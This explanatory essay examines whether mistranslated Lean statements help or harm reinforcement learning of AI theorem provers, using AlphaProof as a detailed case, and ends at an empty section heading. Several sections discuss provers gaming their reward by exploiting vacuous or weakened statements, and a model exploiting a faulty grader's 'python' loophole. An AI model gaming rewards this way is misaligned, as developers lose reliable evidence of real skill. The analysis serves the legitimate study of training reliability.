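# Do misformalized training statements harm or help reinforcement learning of theorem provers?

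## What is a misformalized training statement?

An AI theorem prover is a system that writes mathematical proofs in a language that a computer program can check. It learns mostly by trying to prove a large stock of formal statements, which are mathematical claims in the checker's language, and training on the proofs that pass. People wrote only a small part of that stock. Language models translated much of the rest from textbooks, competitions and web pages, and some of the translations are wrong. A misformalized statement is a translation that the checker can read but that means something different from the original problem. The prover gets the same reward for proving it as for proving a correct translation, which raises the question of whether such statements still build proving skill or do damage.

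### What Lean checks and what it cannot

Most recent provers work in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. As *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes, a Lean proof starts with the theorem as the first goal. A person or machine then enters a tactic, a command that replaces the current goal with others that are hopefully simpler. To prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, an induction tactic leaves two goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts the result only if every step follows from Lean's rules and from existing definitions and theorems.

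Lean can also check a statement that has no proof yet if the writer puts the keyword "sorry" where the proof would go. Lean accepts this placeholder for any goal, so it can check the statement without any search for a proof, as Su, Zhang and Lyu explain in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026). Users can tell the placeholder from a real proof because Lean records it as an extra axiom and will list the axioms behind any theorem on request. A statement with "sorry" is in effect an exercise, and the prover's job is to replace "sorry" with a real proof.

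*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the first. Even the manual's strictest procedure, which rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels (the programs that check proofs), assumes that someone has read the statement and found it right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of test problems for provers, explains that the problem is translated before the kernel runs, so the kernel has no access to anything the translator left out.

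### Why provers need translated statements

A program learning Go can play against itself and so always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has only a set of statements to prove. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) point out that when a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to generate easier ones that lead up to it. They therefore supplied many statements of varied difficulty, so that at any stage some would be just easy enough for the prover. The statements did not need proofs, since the prover would find those itself. They produced some of the statements with a program that generates inequalities and had others written by hand, and they suggested that machine translation of ordinary mathematics might one day supply more.

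Writing formal statements by hand does not produce enough of them. Mathlib, Lean's main library and the work of a large volunteer community, held 161,483 theorems when Yang and colleagues counted them in 2024. Most belong to general theory, and such libraries contain very few competition-style problems. The web has many problems written in natural language. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 of them at high-school and undergraduate level and used a language model to translate them into Lean. This process is called autoformalization, and the model that does it is called a formalizer.

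Other developers did the same. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the source material for its prover AlphaProof was around one million problems. Harmonic also trained its prover, Aristotle, on autoformalized statements because the dataset was too large to formalize by hand (*Aristotle*, 2025). The training corpus for the open prover in *OProver* (2026) contains 1.77 million distinct Lean statements, about eleven times the number of theorems in Mathlib in 2024. Some come from public collections, and others were translated from web pages by a formalizer.

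### How the checker's verdict becomes training

Expert iteration trains a model in rounds. In the version that Polu and colleagues used, the current model searches for a proof of each statement in the set, and Lean checks which searches succeeded. The developers add the successful proofs to the training data, train the model on the enlarged data and repeat the process. With about 25,000 Mathlib statements and one attempt per statement in each round, eight rounds raised the model's pass@1 on other Mathlib statements from 56.3% to 62.6%. (Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.) The improved model then proves statements that the previous model failed to prove, and those proofs enter the next round. A statement on which every search fails adds no proof to the training data.

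Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a numerical reward. In *OProver*, an attempt that Lean verifies receives 0.8, plus 0.2 if its format is correct, and any other attempt receives zero. The algorithm groups the attempts at one theorem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass with the full reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The update makes the model more likely to write proofs like the successes and less likely to write proofs like the failures. *OProver* applies reinforcement learning to hard theorems that the model solves some of the time, where there are both successes and failures to compare.

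The original problem is not used in either calculation. At each step, OProver's model receives the formal statement, some related proofs, its own previous attempt and Lean's error messages, and the reward depends only on Lean. Some developers add a separate filter. When the source included a written proof, *Aristotle* used a model to judge whether the formal proof matched it, and discarded formal proofs that did not. Without such a filter, proving a mistranslated statement receives the same reward as proving a correct translation.

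### The extreme value theorem in three versions

A translation can go wrong in several ways, which set the prover very different tasks. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of a theorem from introductory analysis, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is a closed and bounded set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints.

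Version A assumes that K is a nonempty compact set of real numbers and that the function f is continuous on K. It concludes that ∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x), which means that f reaches its maximum on K at some point x in K. This statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the original problem. Proving it requires both compactness and continuity.

Version B is the same except that it does not assume that K has an element. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point at which a maximum could lie. Version B is therefore a false statement, meaning a misformalized statement that can be refuted, and no amount of search will produce a proof. The mistake is easy to make because version B is the more literal translation. The English sentence does not say that the set must be non-empty either, since mathematicians take this for granted.

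Version C keeps every assumption but swaps the two quantifiers, giving ∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x). Now x may depend on y, so the proof can choose x = y, since f(y) ≤ f(y), and it never uses compactness or continuity. Version C is a weakened statement, which is true but easier to prove than the original, and in this case trivial.

Lean accepts all three statements when "sorry" stands in for the proof, because at that point it checks only that every name is defined and every expression has the type required where it appears. K is a set of real numbers, so it can be called compact. The function f maps real numbers to real numbers, so f(y) and f(x) can be compared with ≤. "For all" and "there exists" can come in either order. Version B passes without the missing assumption because nothing in its conclusion refers to that assumption. Once proofs are supplied, the kernel will accept correct proofs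 of A and C but never a proof of B. Proof checking therefore does not reveal that C no longer states the theorem.

Logic alone cannot settle whether a formal statement is faithful to the original, so somebody has to judge its meaning. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness through provable equivalence. They call a formal statement F ε-faithful if the background theory proves F ↔ I for a proportion of at least 1 − ε of the formal statements I that competent mathematicians would accept as renderings of the original. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because the theory proves each of them separately, so the definition, taken literally, makes version C faithful. Their working method avoids some of this problem by allowing only short, simple proofs of equivalence.

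### Altered and vacuous statements

Reversing the last inequality in version A to f(x) ≤ f(y) gives the theorem that f attains its minimum. This theorem is true, needs the same assumptions, and takes about the same work to prove, but it differs in meaning from the sentence being formalized. It is an altered statement, which is misformalized but still a real problem to prove, because it is neither vacuous nor trivial.

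Ammanamanchi and colleagues found what amounts to another example in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The exercise, from Axler's linear algebra textbook, concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. It asks for a proof that V has a subspace which meets the null space of T only at zero and which T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". The statement is still true without that assumption, although the audit describes it as necessary, because every subspace of a vector space of any dimension has a complement, and a complement of the null space has both required properties. A prover working on the Lean version is therefore asked for a more general theorem than the one in the textbook.

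A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other, so any conclusion follows. Xin and colleagues show one that their formalizer produced. Its conclusion concerns an angle θ, but its hypotheses include the claim that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. When z = 1, the first equation becomes 1 = −1, from which a prover can derive that θ is 5π/3, or anything else, without using trigonometry. This kind of flaw is a loophole because it lets a prover prove the statement without the mathematics that the original problem calls for.

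Contradictions can be harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalized formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, taken from a reference work on special functions. Translating the formal statement back into ordinary language, a common way to check a formalizer's work, gave a version that looked faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that two hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, could not both hold.

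False and weakened statements also occur in practice. One of the formalizers that Su and colleagues trained had to translate a problem from the 1962 Putnam competition about a set S of rational numbers, closed under addition and multiplication. For every rational r, exactly one of three things holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r = 0. The task is to prove that S is the set of positive rationals. The formalizer's version required only that at least one of the three holds. The set of all rationals meets these weaker conditions, so the formalized claim is false.

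Humans make such errors too. In the Lean users' discussion *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey (2022) noticed that a problem OpenAI was using to showcase its prover contained a typo that gave the function f a formula belonging to g. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI replied that student contractors had written the statements. He agreed that the typo made the problem trivial, though the proof remained valid for the statement as written.

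The cause of an error doesn't reliably predict its effect. A missing condition made the extreme value theorem and the Putnam problem false, but left the linear algebra exercise true and more general. The kinds of error also lack sharp boundaries. For example, a translation that keeps an inequality but drops the request to determine when equality holds is weakened, and may still be a serious problem. A statement can also look right but be wrong because of Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero gives zero.

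### How many translations drift

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh used human labels to check 400 randomly drawn outputs from one advanced formalizer in graduate-level analysis, and found that 19% had drifted in meaning in at least one way. Four types of drift, including reordered quantifiers, dropped hypotheses and wrong number types, covered 94% of the flawed cases. The workshop paper doesn't name the formalizer and gives few details of how the pilot was labelled. Two experts independently labelled a separate set of 384 translations, with good agreement, and found a drift rate of 19.4%. This gives the pilot figure some support, but the two figures may not be independent, because the paper refers readers to its account of the second set for details of the pilot.

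This number is in line with other estimates. Xin and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the statements in their own data were still incorrect after filtering. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The system, built on GPT-5.2 with access to Lean's error messages, produced Lean code that compiled for 198 of them. Two language models judged each translation, and three human reviewers examined the 67 that the models had rejected. The reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors, which is 23.8% of all the statements and 27% of those that compiled.

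Newer formalizers do much better. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the two judges, accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A further review by language models classified only 4 of the two models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. However, training sets can remain in use after better formalizers appear. The *OProver* corpus of 2026 still includes older public collections such as Lean-Workbook, so provers trained today may still be trained on statements that older formalizers got wrong.

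One view is that misformalization doesn't matter, because any well-formed statement is useful practice. Proving it takes the same tactics, lemmas and search whether or not anyone intended it. Xin and colleagues train even on proofs that refute wrongly translated statements, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) expands its training set about two and a half times with deliberately mutated statements.

The opposite answer is that flawed statements teach the prover to exploit flaws, because the one-line proof of version C earns the same reward as a real proof of the extreme value theorem and is far easier to find. A prover trained on enough such statements would learn to look for a contradictory hypothesis or a misplaced quantifier before attempting a real proof.

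## Why might a wrong statement still be a good exercise?

The argument for training on mistranslated statements relies on Lean's ability to check whether a proof establishes a formal statement as written, even though Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what its writer meant. In the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue that every translated statement, however unfaithful, is a valid formal problem to prove or refute and is therefore useful for training.

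Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Lean's verdict is right about the formal statement.
2. The prover works from that statement alone.
3. Skill gained on one statement carries over to others.

If all three hold, a mistranslation changes which problems the prover practises but doesn't make any grades wrong, and the practice still helps it solve the problems people care about.

### Testing the premises

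The reliability of the verdict depends mostly on logic and engineering. It is very hard to get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel, but the reward comes from a larger system built around the kernel, which also has to be built carefully. For example, AlphaProof's software uses a private placeholder axiom to close some goals temporarily while the search works on others. Hubert and colleagues therefore recheck every finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

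Time limits can also cause valid proofs to be marked as failures. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) gave Lean 60 seconds per proof while training a prover, and counted a timeout as a failure. They later rechecked 870 timeouts with a limit of 600 seconds. Lean finished checking 797 of them and found 463 (58.1%) valid, which is about 2% of the 24,359 attempts in the sample. These mistakes withhold credit from good proofs but never give credit to bad ones, so they don't weaken the argument much. They can slow learning, though. The same prover finished training at 59.8% pass@1 on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, with a 13-second limit, compared with 62.4% with the 60-second limit.

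This argument assumes that the prover works from the formal statement alone, which depends on the system's design and can be checked by reading the prompt. The premise holds for AlphaProof, whose network receives only Lean's list of current assumptions and goals, but not for provers that also read the informal problem, such as the one trained in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

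The argument depends most on whether skill carries over, which is an empirical question. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from statements that were never translations. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, fine-tuned an existing prover on 500,000 samples from STP, a system that makes up its own conjectures and tries to prove them. Pass@32 rose from 46.2% to 54.9% on miniF2F and from 14.3% to 16.8% on ProofNet, the undergraduate benchmark. These conjectures have no original to be faithful to, so a statement evidently doesn't need to be a faithful translation to be worth practising on.

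In the next stage of the same experiment, Kim and Yun used reinforcement learning on 10,000 STP samples, rewarding only complete proofs, but pass@32 on ProofNet stayed at 16.8%. The statements may not have been the reason, because adding rewards for individual tactics raised it to 17.6%, though that gain is about as large as the measurement error. The training set's subject matter may also limit how well training transfers to a benchmark. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that four common training collections covered the areas of mathematics in miniF2F well but matched ProofNet poorly.

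This reasoning applies to right and wrong statements alike, but the kind of error surely matters. Proving the minimum version of the extreme value theorem takes all the skills that proving the original does, while proving the version with swapped quantifiers takes almost none. However, if useful habits carry over from one statement to another, the habit of looking for flaws may too.

### What misformalization changes in the objective

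The argument can be put in a formula. Let S be a formal statement, p a proof attempt, and V(S, p) the verdict, which is 1 if Lean accepts p as a proof of S and 0 otherwise. Training tries to maximize

J = E[V(S, p)], with S drawn from D and p drawn from the prover's attempts at S.

D is the distribution of training statements, and E is the average over both draws. Ji and colleagues write their prover's basic objective in essentially this form. For a fixed S, the average of V over attempts is the prover's expected pass rate on S, so J is the expected pass rate across the training set. A formalizer's mistakes change D, but V remains exact for every statement in D.

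The formula also shows where the carry-over premise enters. Suppose a share m of the statements are wrong. Then J = (1 − m)·F + m·W, where F is the average pass rate on the faithful statements and W the average on the wrong ones. The developer wants F to rise, but training follows the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest. A small step of size η in that direction changes F by about

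η·[(1 − m)·|∇F|² + m·(∇F · ∇W)].

The first term in the brackets is never negative. The second is positive if changes that help with wrong statements also help with faithful ones, and negative if the two conflict. If they are unrelated, the second term is zero and the wrong statements waste their share of the step. With one statement in five wrong, ∇F · ∇W would have to fall below −4|∇F|² for the step to make the prover worse on faithful statements. That would take a strong conflict, which suggests that a moderate error rate is more likely to waste training than to reverse it. But the calculation covers only one small step of the simplest method. It doesn't rule out a harmful tendency that builds up over many steps, and practical methods give some statements much more weight than others.

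### A wrong task and a wrong grade

On this account, misformalization is a task error, meaning that the prover works on a different problem from the one intended but gets the right grade for it. A reward error is a wrong grade, in which the prover gets credit for a problem it has not solved. Researchers have studied reward errors much more than task errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in language model training and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

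Random grading errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold from J′, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. The model improves when J′ is above zero and drifts when it is zero. Below zero, wrong answers become dominant. In one experiment, Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

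Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another of the surveyed experiments, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. Milikic and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem while training a Lean prover. To save time, they let language models predict whether Lean would accept proofs it had not finished checking. The share of invalid proofs that their best predictor accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250, when a much weaker predictor was accepting 99.6%. The prover trained with the best predictor still performed about as well as the one trained on Lean alone (62.2% and 62.4% pass@1 on miniF2F), perhaps because Lean still supplied about 43% of the verdicts.

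A wrong answer key leaves the question intact but makes the grade wrong, so a model that reasons correctly loses credit. Researchers disagree about how much this harms training. Some found large gains even from training on entirely incorrect answers, but *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes that result mainly to correct answers left in the supposedly wrong data. A mistranslated Lean statement doesn't cause this problem, because a correct proof of the statement as written still earns credit.

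The line between the two kinds of error depends on what the developer means by success. Gupta and Joshi define errors relative to the designer's intended reward, and they count Lean among the fallible graders because it checks proofs only against the formal statement. If the developer intends to reward solving the original problem, a one-line proof of the swapped-quantifier theorem earns a reward by mistake. Calling this a task error doesn't change what happened or make it harmless.

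The "python" case is still different, because a model can write "python" in answer to any question. A prover that only writes proofs can't put a contradictory hypothesis into a sound statement, so the flaw is limited to inputs that already contain it. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular inputs, which the model cannot trigger, either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. The training results in their main comparison come from answer checkers, software tests and learned judges rather than from Lean with mistranslated statements, so this is only an analogy, though a fairly close one.

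### How far one statement moves the prover

Some wrong statements influence training more than others. Many provers learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares rewards within a group of attempts, as in the earlier example with two successes in eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

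With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on the pass rate q. The average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted proof therefore has advantage (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q), and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the accepted proof gets √7 ≈ +2.65 and each of the seven rejected ones gets −√(1/7) ≈ −0.38. If all attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the statement has no effect.

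The large figure for a rare success can mislead about the size of a statement's whole update, because it applies to only one proof out of eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out that when k of G attempts succeed, the whole update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average directions of the accepted and rejected attempts. The factor √(k(G − k))/G is largest when half the attempts succeed.

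| Accepted attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof | Size factor of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected | 0 |

The prover fails every attempt at a false statement, because no proof exists, and it soon solves a trivial one every time. Both kinds of statement then drop out of the update without anyone having to identify them.

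A flaw that the prover finds only sometimes does affect training. Suppose a vacuous statement has a contradiction that is hard to see, and one attempt in eight exploits it while the other seven try the intended mathematics and fail. GRPO makes the successful attempt more likely and the other seven less likely. The successful attempt gets more than two and a half times the weight of an accepted proof in an evenly split group, and the statement as a whole has about two-thirds of the maximum size factor. A faithful problem that the prover solves once in eight tries gets the same numbers, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the proof works. If the exploit keeps succeeding, the pass rate climbs towards 1 and the statement stops affecting training, but only after the prover has learned to exploit the contradiction.

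Group size affects how often this happens, because a group contributes only if it contains at least one success and one failure (*Prompts Live on an Arc*, 2026). If the prover has a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, eight attempts will include at least one success about 34% of the time, and 32 attempts about 81%. A lone success among 32 has an advantage of √31, or about 5.6. Larger groups therefore help the prover learn from hard faithful problems and also expose more hidden flaws.

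Statements that drop out still use computing time. Milikic and colleagues trained on 128 problems per step with eight attempts at each. If 13 of those problems were false, the prover would learn nothing from 104 of the 1,024 attempts. Under some algorithms, false statements don't drop out. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. Its training method is based on VAPO, which compares each attempt's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. A false statement can then make the prover less likely to repeat whatever it tried, until the predicted reward falls to −1.

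Expert iteration trains only on successful proofs, so a false statement still adds nothing. For the vacuous statement above, the one exploit enters the training data, but the methods used in the seven honest failures are not penalized. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) compares the objectives behind such methods. The plainest form of reinforcement learning maximizes the chance of success c itself, GRPO in an idealized form maximizes 2·arcsin(√c), and sampling until correct answers appear and then training on them maximizes log c. At c = 1/8, a small rise in the chance of success counts about three times as much under GRPO as under the plain method, and eight times as much under the logarithm. Training on successes alone can therefore put even more weight on rare successes than GRPO does.

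Trivial statements also persist longer in expert iteration. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), each round starts again from the same base model and fine-tunes it on all the proofs collected so far. Unless the developer removes it, a one-line proof of a trivial statement can stay in the data round after round, even when it would already have stopped affecting training under GRPO.

### What pass-rate filters select

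Many developers do filter, mostly to avoid wasting attempts on statements the prover won't learn from. For Leanabell-Prover, Zhang and colleagues made 32 attempts at each candidate statement and kept those with between 2 and 16 successes, because they wanted problems that were fairly hard but still left the model room to explore. For Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues translated problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics, made eight attempts at each, and kept those with pass rates from 1/8 to 1/2. *Pythagoras-Prover* similarly keeps a problem during training when between one and five of eight attempts succeed. *Seed-Prover 1.5* discards statements that the model proves more than three times in a light trial. Because that rule sets only an upper limit, a false statement passes it.

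A filter with both pass-rate limits removes false statements and most trivial ones, but it measures how hard a statement is for one particular prover, not whether the translation is faithful. Ji and colleagues filtered translated NuminaMath problems separately for two provers and ended up with 3,800 statements for one and 1,700 for the other, although a translation's faithfulness doesn't depend on the prover. Faithful problems that are too hard are removed along with the false statements, while altered statements and vacuous ones with well-hidden contradictions can pass. The Leanabell filters also keep pass rates at or below one half, a range that includes statements with a flaw the prover finds only occasionally. In that range, each accepted proof has at least as much weight as each rejected one.

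Checking faithfulness takes a separate test. Zhang and colleagues ran the two tests from *Goedel-Prover* on their own formalizer, which scored 77.6% for compiling and only 49.0% for faithfulness.

A pass-rate filter could lower or raise the share of wrong statements in such a collection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 translations are faithful and 50 are wrong, and that 10 of the wrong ones have pass rates in the accepted range. If 20 of the faithful ones also qualify, the filter cuts the share of wrong statements from a half to a third. If the faithful problems are mostly too hard and only 5 qualify, the share rises to two-thirds.

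## How did AlphaProof train on imperfect translations, and what does its success show?

Hubert and colleagues claim that a translated statement is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem, a claim that predates their paper. Jason Rute summarized a talk by David Silver, one of AlphaProof's developers, in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion among Lean users. According to Rute, the team translated each problem in many ways and was happy whether a translation was true or false. Hubert made a looser claim in the news article *DeepMind's latest*: "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations."

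### A million problems, 80 million statements

In AlphaProof, a 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and a tree search tries them out in Lean. Before reinforcement learning, the network learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 Mathlib examples, each pairing a state in a human-written proof with the tactic the human used there. Reinforcement learning depended on having far more statements to practise on, which meant building a formalizer.

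The formalizer started as Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, ranging from pre-algebra to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For about 50 of them, the experts also wrote out their reasoning. Gemini used those 50 as a guide to generate reasoning for the other translations, which brought the training set to about 7,000 examples.

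AlphaProof helped expand this set to about 70,000. The formalizer repeatedly translated problems that already had a reference statement, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to its reference. When it succeeded, the team added the translation and its reasoning to the formalizer's training data.

This check is stricter for hard problems than for easy ones. Like Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness, it accepts any two theorems as equivalent if AlphaProof can quickly prove each of them, so some weakened translations of easy problems may have entered the formalizer's training data as good examples. When the reference is too hard to prove outright, AlphaProof has to derive it from the translation, and a weakened translation will rarely be strong enough to prove it.

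The final corpus held around 80 million Lean statements from about 1 million problems, or 80 per problem on average. The team produced several distinct translations of each problem and reran the source problems through the formalizer as it improved. Many competition problems ask for an answer ("find all n such that ..."), but a Lean theorem has to state one, so the team also collected plausible answers and inserted them during translation. A wrong answer made the statement false even when the rest of the translation was correct.

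Producing many translations of a problem raises the chance that at least one is faithful. If each had a one-in-three chance and the errors were independent, ten translations would include a faithful one 98% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because a formalizer that mistranslates a problem once is likely to do so again. Still, producing more translations gives a faithful version of more problems, though it also produces more wrong statements. Hubert and colleagues write that the wrong ones were often resolved quickly during training, or were sometimes "interesting problems in their own right". They don't report how many fell into either group, and outsiders can't count them because the paper links to the corrected benchmarks but not to the training statements.

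### What the formalizer's scores measure

Shortly before the 2024 IMO, the team tested the final formalizer on 50 past IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation of each problem. The formalizer translated 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems correctly. Its IMO accuracy was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics, which would correspond to 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems.

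If the training set had the same error rate as the test, about 40% of it, or 32 million statements, would be wrong. That estimate could be too high or too low, because the test differed from the training set in several ways. IMO and Putnam problems are hard to state in Lean, while the training problems covered "a wide range of difficulties", as Google DeepMind put it, and the easier ones were presumably easier to translate. This difference would make the estimate too high.

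Other differences would make it worse. For the test, the formalizer produced many candidates and submitted one, chosen with the help of majority voting, a syntax check, a consistency check against the original wording, and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the candidate. The training set kept many distinct translations of the same problem, so it could include translations that majority voting would have rejected. It also grew during the project, while the formalizer was still improving. The test used only 50 problems, so even for IMO problems alone, a 95% confidence interval around the 60% figure runs from about 46% to 72%.

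AlphaProof did not spend equal effort on every statement, so even an exact error rate for the corpus would not give the error rate of what the system learned from.

### Which statements got the search time

A program called the matchmaker chose which statement to attempt next and how much search to allow. For each attempt, it chose at random, with equal probability, whether to try to prove or disprove the statement. It then set the statement's priority based on the results of recent attempts. Hubert and colleagues list the priority weights in their supplement, and the kinds of misformalized statement likely to receive each weight follow from the rules for assigning them.

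| Record of the statement | Weight | Misformalized statements likely to have this record |
|---|---|---|
| New, tried only a few times, or solved in some recent attempts but not all | 1.0 | All of them at first; later, those with a flaw that AlphaProof finds only sometimes |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 | False statements that AlphaProof cannot refute |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 | Trivial statements and vacuous ones with an obvious contradiction |
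| Disproved | 0 | All other false statements |

AlphaProof's first attempt at a statement got a budget of 250 simulations, each of which extends one path through the tree of possible proofs. Every recent failure multiplied the next budget by 1.17, up to a maximum of 16,000 simulations. Eight failures in a row therefore used about 3,700 simulations in total, less than a quarter of the maximum for a single attempt. Because budgets started small, false statements that AlphaProof could refute early and trivial ones that it kept proving took up very little of the training run.

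The limit is weaker for false statements that AlphaProof could not refute. The weights control how often the matchmaker selects a statement, but not how long each attempt lasts. If the weights act as relative chances of selection, a statement at the maximum budget is selected a tenth as often as a new one but can use 64 times as much search per attempt, or 6.4 times as much overall. The budget grows to give AlphaProof a real chance of solving hard problems, but the matchmaker can't distinguish a hard, faithful problem from a false statement whose counterexample is hard to find. However, Hubert and colleagues report that only a fraction of the corpus remained undecided by the end of training, which limits how much search such false statements could have wasted.

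A vacuous statement with a well-hidden contradiction got the top weight while AlphaProof solved it only some of the time. The pass-rate filters of other provers have the same weakness.

As in expert iteration, the network learned only from successful attempts, which included both proofs and disproofs. AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for each tactic it used, to encourage short proofs. If a flaw in the translation allows a shorter proof than the intended mathematics does, this reward favours the proof that exploits the flaw.

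Human proofs may have counteracted some of this. The team drew 10% of each training batch from the Mathlib examples, whose theorems people had written directly in Lean. With 4,096 examples per batch and about a million training steps, each of the 300,000 human examples appeared nearly 1,400 times on average. This repetition could have kept the network close to ordinary ways of proving things despite anything it picked up from bad translations, but Hubert and colleagues don't measure its effect separately.

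The team also added about 3,500 problems that people had formalized, including the translations experts wrote for the formalizer. These were only about 0.004% of the starting statements, so they probably account for little of what AlphaProof learned unless the matchmaker selected them unusually often.

### Results on problems that people formalized

The developers tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. They corrected the first, miniF2F, after finding statements that were disprovable or had contradictory hypotheses. The second was 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the definitions it needs. The third was 189 Putnam problems from even-numbered years since 1990. Before translation, the team removed source documents that were too similar to any test problem, so that AlphaProof would not practise on the test.

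The amount of computing allowed per problem made a large difference. A TPU day is one day of work by a TPU, a Google chip for running neural networks. In the last two rows of the table, AlphaProof also used test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

| Method and computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
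|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system in the comparison, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of translation errors, because the systems also differed in their search methods and computing budgets.

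AlphaProof began reinforcement learning with only general pretraining and training on Mathlib examples, and its scores on miniF2F, the IMO problems and the Putnam problems then rose steadily. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search simulations each, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more. People wrote the test statements, while a formalizer produced almost all the training statements, so these results are direct evidence that skill gained on an imperfect corpus carries over to real problems.

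Hubert and colleagues also point to AlphaProof's growing success on the training statements, which they describe as mastery of the curriculum. This is much weaker evidence, since proving a vacuous statement counts as much towards that success as proving a faithful one.

Translating this corpus took about 100,000 TPU days over the whole project, more than the roughly 80,000 TPU days of the main training run. That is about 108 seconds of chip time per statement for translation and 86 seconds for training. With this much compute, a team can tolerate many wasted attempts. The same error rate might matter much more for a group that can run only a few thousand attempts.

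### Training on variants that translate nothing

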